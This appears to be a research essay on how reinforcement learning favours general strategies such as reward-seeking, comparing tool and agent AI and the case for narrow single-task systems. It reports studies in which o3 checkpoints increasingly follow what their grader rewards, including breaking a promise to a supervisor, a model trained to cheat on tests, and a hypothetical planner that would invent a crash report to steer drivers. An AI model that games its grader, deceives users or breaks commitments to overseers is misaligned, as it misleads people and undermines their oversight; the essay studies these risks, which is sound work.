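Reinforcement learning might favour general strategies even if no one designs it to. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait is any property that a model's responses can have, such as mentioning the process that grades them. The framework predicts that, at fixed training compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

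The basic mechanism is selection, as in evolution. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show separately that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes how traits change during reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's frequency as

Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is 1 for responses that have the trait and 0 for the rest, w is the factor by which training increases a response's weight, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with the trait gain more weight than average.

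Suppose 20% of a model's responses mention the grader. Of these, 60% are right, compared with 40% of the others. If training doubles the weight of every right answer, the covariance between a response's weight and whether it mentions the grader is 0.032, and the mean weight, w̄, is 1.44. Dividing the first by the second shows that the share of responses that mention the grader rises by 2.2 points in one step.

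A trait can spread without causing success. For example, a model might mention the grader mainly in long responses, which are right more often because they are long. Mentions of the grader would then spread too. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and their estimates closely tracked the traits of language models during training with GRPO.

#### Why variety matters at fixed compute

A model can often succeed in an environment with either a rule that works only there or a strategy that works everywhere. Training in that environment strengthens both, but only the general strategy is also strengthened by training in other environments.

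In an invented example, the general strategy starts with 1/1,000 the weight of each special rule. Each update in an environment doubles the weight of every method that works there, and the developer can run at most 12 updates in total.

| Environments | Updates in each | Growth of each special rule | Growth of the general strategy | General strategy compared with a special rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
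| 1 | 12 | 4,096-fold | 4,096-fold | 1,000 times rarer |
| 3 | 4 | 16-fold | 4,096-fold | About 4 times rarer |
| 6 | 2 | 4-fold | 4,096-fold | About equally common |
| 12 | 1 | 2-fold | 4,096-fold | About twice as common |

Every row uses the same total amount of training, so adding environments reduces the training for each special rule but not for the general strategy.

The example exaggerates the effect, because real updates get smaller once a model usually succeeds. It also assumes that a strategy strengthened in one environment becomes equally strong in all of them. If nothing carried over, the general strategy would strengthen no faster than the special rules, even with varied environments. The prediction therefore depends on how much the network uses the same machinery in different environments.

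The post *Physics of RL* presents an earlier toy model with a similar result for reward-seeking. With enough variety, reward-seeking eventually dominates, however rare it was before training. The variety needed grows roughly as a power of that initial rarity, since the boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

A general search procedure could spread in the same way, since it also works in many environments, but so could any other general strategy. Whichever was more common at the start, or succeeded more often, would have the advantage.

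### Does a model learn to please its grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether one such strategy does become more common. They call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In ordinary tests, this looks just like doing what the developer wants, because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the work, explains how they separated the two:

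1. They wrote large numbers of artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and compared what they did.

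The researchers measured the grader gap, which is the difference between the two copies in how often they show the behaviour. The gap is zero if the model ignores both authorities, positive if it follows the grader, and negative if it follows the other authority. Two copies are needed because reading about a behaviour could make the model show it more often, whoever preferred it. The researchers taught the preferences through training because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect a test.

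They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They started with harmless coding style choices, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, tended to rise during training, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the later versions had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just better at absorbing facts from documents.

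In a test of honesty, o3 had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

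Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose tendencies they knew. The gap was 86 points in a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward, and 33 points in the ordinary version. When they trained models to flatter one particular authority, the method identified that authority on short programming tasks.

The effect may not be universal. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The two models and their training differ in many ways, and the amount or variety of training could explain the different results.

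The o3 results are good evidence that a strategy useful in many environments can spread during reinforcement learning. They don't show whether training on a variety of environments causes this, because the researchers compared stages of one run, and later stages had more training. Testing this would require runs with equal compute and different numbers of environments.

The late version of o3 also resembles a retargetable system, since changing its beliefs about the grader redirected its behaviour towards a different goal. But the model only had to choose between two things it already knew how to do. It could have chosen by following a learned rule such as "do what the grader rewards", without comparing plans.

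### Variety or a tight budget?

A general procedure could arise because a network lacks the resources for a separate solution to each task, or because its tasks differ so much that separate solutions don't work. As with the mazes, the first explanation fits a shortage of storage better than a shortage of compute, because a limit on the compute per answer can prevent the network from using a general procedure.

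In the invented example with 12 updates, a tight inference budget can outweigh the help that varied environments give the general strategy. Suppose the budget makes the general strategy succeed less often, so that each update multiplies its weight by 1.5 instead of 2. With 12 environments, the general strategy ends up about 15 times rarer than a special rule, instead of twice as common. With only one environment, it ends up more than 30,000 times rarer.

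In most experiments that varied the compute budget, training carried over better to new problems when the model could use more compute on each one. When Guez and colleagues trained Sokoban networks on relatively few levels, the success rate on new levels fell much less for the network with more computation per move. In the card game, Chu and colleagues let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. Reinforcement learning improved its results under the changed rules by about half a point with one attempt per problem, and by about 6 points with ten. Kalwar and colleagues trained a model to answer graph-colouring problems directly, and it did far worse on the harder graphs than a version that could still write thousands of tokens.

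The best contrary evidence comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, whose model learned reusable shortcuts under a tight token limit, so a tight budget can favour reusable parts. But these shortcuts are amortized computation, and they carried over to harder problems in the same system of rules, not to other goals or subjects.

The evidence for variety is more direct in small networks. Saparov and colleagues' graph networks learned to search at long distances only when training balanced short and long problems. The unbalanced training also included many different graphs, but its range of distances was different, and the networks learned to handle hardly more than the range they saw. We would expect this from Ruthenis's argument about variety, though the variety has to be of the right kind.

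On present evidence, what a network can generalise to depends mainly on what varied in its training, and this applies to all three kinds of transfer. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of Sokoban levels learned to plan on new levels, but always for the same goal. Networks trained on graphs with a different goal in each example learned to accept any goal, but only on graphs. Language models have been trained on the widest range of subjects, and they transfer best to the subjects that appeared most in their training. This evidence suggests that varied tasks are the more likely cause of generality.

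## What this means for AI built for a single task

On that evidence, a developer who trains a network from scratch on one task should get a network with narrow abilities. The network may still be agentic, because a system can pursue a goal without being able to do much else. Training it may also not be the cheapest option, now that general models can do many jobs that once needed a dedicated model.

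### What search lacks

A route planner searches for the best route, displays it and stops. An agentic system chooses what to do. In the simplest account, it takes the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

where w is a possible later state of the world, P(w | a) is the probability of that state if the system takes the action, U(w) is how well the state meets the goal, and the sum covers all such states.

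The route planner would need four additions to work this way. First, it would need an objective about the world, U, because its present score depends only on the stored map and is the same whether or not anyone drives the route. Second, it would need a model of what its own actions do, P. Third, it would need the means to act, such as a motor, a bank account or permission to run code. Fourth, it would have to persist, which the formula leaves out. After each action it must choose again, with the same objective and enough memory to continue what it began. The chess transformer sometimes fails to do this, switching back and forth between two winning routes.

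### Three systems compared

All four conditions come in degrees, so the answers for real systems are rarely a plain yes or no.

| | Chess engine | Protein-structure predictor | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective about the world | Only about the game | No | Yes, usually in its instructions |
| Model of what its actions do | Exact, for legal moves | No | Partial |
| Means to act | Moves on a board | No | Any code it may run |
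| Persistence | One game | No | One job, longer if it saves files |

The chess engine is agentic within the game because it picks moves for their consequences and keeps trying to win until the game ends. But its model contains only pieces and squares, so its search can't include distracting its opponent, even if that would help. *AGI isn't just a technology*, an essay that treats agency as a spectrum, gives chess programs limited agency for a similar reason. Searching a thousand times as many positions would make the engine a better player but wouldn't widen the range of goals it can pursue.

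A protein-structure predictor takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the shape the protein folds into. It might generate several shapes and keep the one with the highest confidence score, which would be explicit search. It still wouldn't be agentic, because the score rates the predicted shape and not what happens after someone reads the prediction. The calculation doesn't represent a chemist who might use the prediction, even though a wrong answer could mislead them.

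A coding agent is a language model that can write and run programs until it finishes a job. When it repairs software, its objective might be to make a set of tests pass. It predicts what an edit will do, can make the edit through a command line, and can read its record of earlier attempts.

The same kind of agent can also control a robot. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested whether language models with coding tools could control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. One of the ten tasks was to deliver checkmate in one move as Black. A chess engine only has to find the move, but the robot also had to leave the board in the final position and let go of the piece. Each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then faced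 ten new scenes, starting each from a copy of those files, so it could use what it had saved in practice but nothing from earlier test scenes.

### AI that only advises

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, for neglecting AI that has no means to act. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reprints that part of the critique. It compares two programs that use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The "agent" then carries out the action, while the "tool" shows a person the calculation, the likely consequences and the other good options.

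Google Maps is a tool in this sense, and so is a chess engine that lists moves with their scores. Karnofsky thought that almost all software could run this way and that a very capable AI probably could too. People could inspect its reasoning, and it would have no motive to mislead them. If it lacked data, it would recommend that people collect more instead of collecting it itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that most of the difficulty remains even if the AI only recommends plans and doesn't carry them out. To give good advice about the world, a planner still needs an objective, a model of the world, and some way to choose among far more plans than it can check. It also has to explain its choice. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of move sequences. Requiring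 the plan to be understandable replaces this problem with another, because the planner then optimises what people believe about the plan.

One commenter on Karnofsky's objection asked what such a planner predicts. It could predict what happens if people carry out a plan, or what happens if it displays the plan. Suppose a driver's usual route takes 40 minutes and the best route takes 30. If the program shows the true times, the driver switches routes 60% of the time, and the average trip takes 34 minutes. If it also reports a crash on the usual route that never happened, the driver switches 95% of the time, and the average falls to 30.5 minutes. A program that scores the effects of its own display would choose the false report, even though it controls only the display, while a program that scores routes would gain nothing from it.

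Good advice might also lead to agency more directly. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI itself is among the most effective resources its owner has. The best plan the AI can find may therefore be for its owner to let it act.

Developers can separate calculating from acting, as Karnofsky argued, but the systems built since show that joining the two is just as easy. A language model that only answers questions becomes an agent when someone connects it to a command line and runs it in a loop. Artificial Analysis did this with only a coding tool and a simulated body. So whether a general model is a tool or an agent depends on how people deploy it, and they can change that after training.

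### Do agents outperform tools?

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) predicts that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. One is that people are slow. If human checking takes up a share h of the time a process needs, then no improvement in the AI can make the process more than

1 / h

times faster. When checking takes half the time, the limit is a factor of two. People may eventually add more mistakes than they catch, too. In "advanced chess", human players choose moves with the help of chess programs. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the humans contributed a lot by choosing among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, games increasingly turned on human errors, some of them as trivial as a misplaced click.

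Gwern also argues that agency improves thinking itself. A system gets more from the same resources if it can choose what to compute, which data to learn from and what to try next. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. An agent can also always decide not to act, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool.

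That last step is true of the best possible agent, but training may not find that agent. Wang's knapsack network, for example, could choose when to stop searching but sometimes did worse than a fixed search would have. Gwern does add the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

A bigger problem is that many of Gwern's examples are choices about computation. A network that decides which part of an image to examine, or how many times to run its layers, needs no objective about the outside world and can't change anything there by making those choices. Pressure to use compute efficiently favours systems that control their own computing, but it favours access to the world only when the job requires information or effects that the system can't get any other way.

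Controlling a robot is such a job. In October 2026, four general models controlled robots in a simulated test called RoboColiseum. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a report from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes what happened when the researchers removed parts of the control system. Removing feedback on how far each movement had missed lowered the success rate at following instructions from 90% to 80% and lengthened the average run from 33 minutes to 58. Without a record of its earlier steps, the system could put a block into a box in only two of four layouts, while the complete system managed all four. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed placement. Four layouts is a very small sample, but this kind of failure is what we would expect from a system without persistence.

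Restricting a system's actions also seems to hurt its performance. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 25% of attempts at a simple test when it could only pick from a set of ready-made movements with text descriptions, but in 90% of attempts at a harder test when it guided the arms itself using camera images. The two versions probably differ in other ways too, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference.

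A tool can have large effects without acting, because people act on what it displays. Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly accuse route planners of making traffic worse. A planner that finds the best route for each driver separately can slow everyone down. Removing a system's means to act therefore protects less when millions of people follow its advice without checking it.

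### Bounded services and a general model

Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that general ability doesn't require a general agent. Many services, each doing one kind of task with limited time and resources, could together do everything people want from AI. Drexler didn't think this made agents harmless, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later remark in which Drexler takes for granted that concerns about agents are important.

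Protein design is a good test of Drexler's argument because specialised models dominated it until recently. OpenAI trained one, GPT-4b micro, described in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*. In November 2026, the company reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models can design proteins using reasoning and code.

*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), describes a case in which GPT-6.2 had to design a small protein that binds to a receptor called IL-7Rα. The model first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran programs to explore which shapes and amino acids would support that interaction. For the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional structures, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates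 to test. *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026), from the Chinese site 金融界, reports that the models used for screening included the structure predictors Boltz-2 and ESMFold2.

Together these parts carry out an explicit search, in which the general model generates candidates and the specialised ones evaluate them. The protein company Onava then made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Of those 35, 18 bound to the same one of the five targets, according to the Japanese site oaoage in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

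The table compares OpenAI's general models with specialised ones.

| Test | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a protein around a fixed piece | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Small proteins that bound in the laboratory | 10.9% | 19% (RFdiffusion) |

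The first three rows are computer tests, and oaoage mentions that memorised answers may have affected some of them. An unreleased internal model scored the 43.7%, but GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that test. The laboratory figures are only roughly comparable because they come from separate experiments, and the 19% is from RFdiffusion's original paper.

General models have caught up with specialised ones in several kinds of protein design. They remain weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, which is what specialised structure predictors do. Drexler's bounded services are still used here, but as tools for a general model that does most of the inventing. The specialised models are also becoming less separate. *AMix-2* (2026) describes a model that reads and writes both text and protein sequences, so it can replace several task-specific models.

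#### Programs that search on a model's behalf

Vendrov doubted that training on fixed compute produces internal search, and concluded from this that an agent trained end to end might be safer than a tool that writes a program for each problem. Human programmers like short programs that search for whatever maximises a simple objective. A tool trained on their code would write such programs too, and simple objectives tend to leave out things that matter. Vendrov called the idea speculative.

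The protein designs show how such an omission could happen. A program that searches for the strongest binding ignores whether the protein also binds to other things, stays stable or is safe to use. OpenAI's laboratory tests didn't cover those questions either. But people can read an objective in a program and add what is missing, which is much harder when the objective is in a network's weights.

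Developers no longer face quite the choice that Vendrov described. The coding agents that control robots are trained networks that write the programs they act with. They could combine the dangers of both designs, or a readable program could make a trained agent easier to check. None of the robot or protein tests measured either effect.

### Cost pulls two ways

A specialised model is usually smaller and costs less to run, but a general model can spread its training cost over many more uses. If S is the cost of building the specialist, N is the number of times people use it and s is the cost of running it once, each use costs

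S / N + s

For a general model with training cost G, running cost g and M uses across all tasks, each use costs

G / M + g

G may be thousands of times larger than S, and G / M can still be smaller than S / N. The customer of an existing general model doesn't pay G directly, only a price p per use. For that customer, a specialist that works equally well becomes cheaper after

N = S / (p − s)

uses. This is the same calculation as for stored answers and search, with the general model in the place of the search.

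In robotics, the number of tasks a specialist system must do to pay for itself can change quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, using about $115 in tokens and 30 minutes for each task it completes. A hypothetical specialist that costs $500,000 to develop and 5 cents per task to run would pay for itself after about 4,350 tasks. Playground calculates that if progress continues at the pace of the past three months, in a year the language model will finish nine in ten, at about $12 each. The specialist would then need about 42,000 tasks to pay for itself. At the slower pace of the past two years, the language model would finish only about a quarter.

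In October, four general models did better than specialised robot models on RoboColiseum at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model, Paimon, at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. By late November, language models held the first two places in Playground's index, which combines many robot tests, ahead of every model designed for robots.

The models still can't do everything. In Artificial Analysis's test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Across all the models tested, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got all the laundry into the washing machine.

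The winning models may also be less general than they look. Playground compared 21 language models and found that those that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots. GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above what its coding results predicted, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored well above. Playground believes the developers trained both models specifically for robotics, although its public results can't confirm this. If so, the developers still built specialised skills, but put them into models they could also sell for other purposes.

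When each answer must use as little compute as possible, it is hard to beat a specialist model trained to answer briefly, either through distillation or, like DatologyAI's image model, on concise examples. This may partly explain the division of labour in protein design, since screening means running the same evaluation on every candidate.

A narrow system that answers mostly by amortized computation and needs little agency is cheaper at high volume, while a general agent is cheaper at low volume. A buyer who chooses the agent gets all its other abilities, whether or not the job needs them. There are many more small jobs than large ones, and nobody will pay to develop a specialist for most small jobs. Economic pressure could therefore put agentic systems into many jobs that don't need an agent.

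### Design choices and the evidence for them

A developer of a single-task system can limit the variety of its training tasks. The evidence that this limits ability is fairly strong for small networks trained from scratch, such as the Sokoban players, which learned to pursue only one goal. It is weaker for a general model adapted to one job, since Huan and colleagues' model improved in other subjects after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Training a model to imitate short answers can leave it much narrower. In Kalwar and colleagues' study, the model that learned to answer graph-colouring problems directly could no longer solve any of the school mathematics problems. But a model that fails a test may still have the underlying ability, and further training might bring it back. To be more certain that a system is narrow, a developer could train a new, small network on the specialised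 model's answers. These experiments measured only what the models could do, not harm.

Leaving out recurrence and long reasoning limits how many steps a system can take before it answers. Theory and experiments both provide strong evidence that this makes some problems impossible or much harder. Such a system may still be able to plan. Feedforward Sokoban networks form long plans in one pass, and chess networks look several moves ahead. When a job needs many steps, written reasoning has an advantage over recurrence because people can read at least some of what the system is doing.

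The strongest argument is for restricting access to actions. A structure predictor with no network connection can't send an email, whatever it has learned. The robot tests suggest that restrictions and missing feedback also make a system worse at jobs that require action, which gives developers a reason to lift the restrictions and provide the feedback. How much protection remains when people follow the system's advice is much less certain, and depends on whether they can check it. Karnofsky suggested a gradual approach for data collection that could apply more widely. The system first proposes each step for human review, and people stop reviewing a particular kind of step only after experience has shown that it works as intended.

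The developer can also choose where to state the objective. In a search program, it is a line of code that people can read and change. People can also read an objective in a prompt, but its effect depends on how the network interprets it. An objective that arises from rewards in training exists only in the weights, if it exists at all, and may differ from the reward. The Sokoban network and Langosco and colleagues' coin-collecting agent provide good evidence of such differences. The prompt doesn't always determine behaviour either, since o3's behaviour changed with what it had learned about its grader, although its instructions stayed the same. The case for writing the objective in code is weaker, because a readable objective can still leave out something important. To measure the difference, researchers could build the same single-task system in all three ways, change the task slightly,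 and see which version fails in ways its developers didn't expect.
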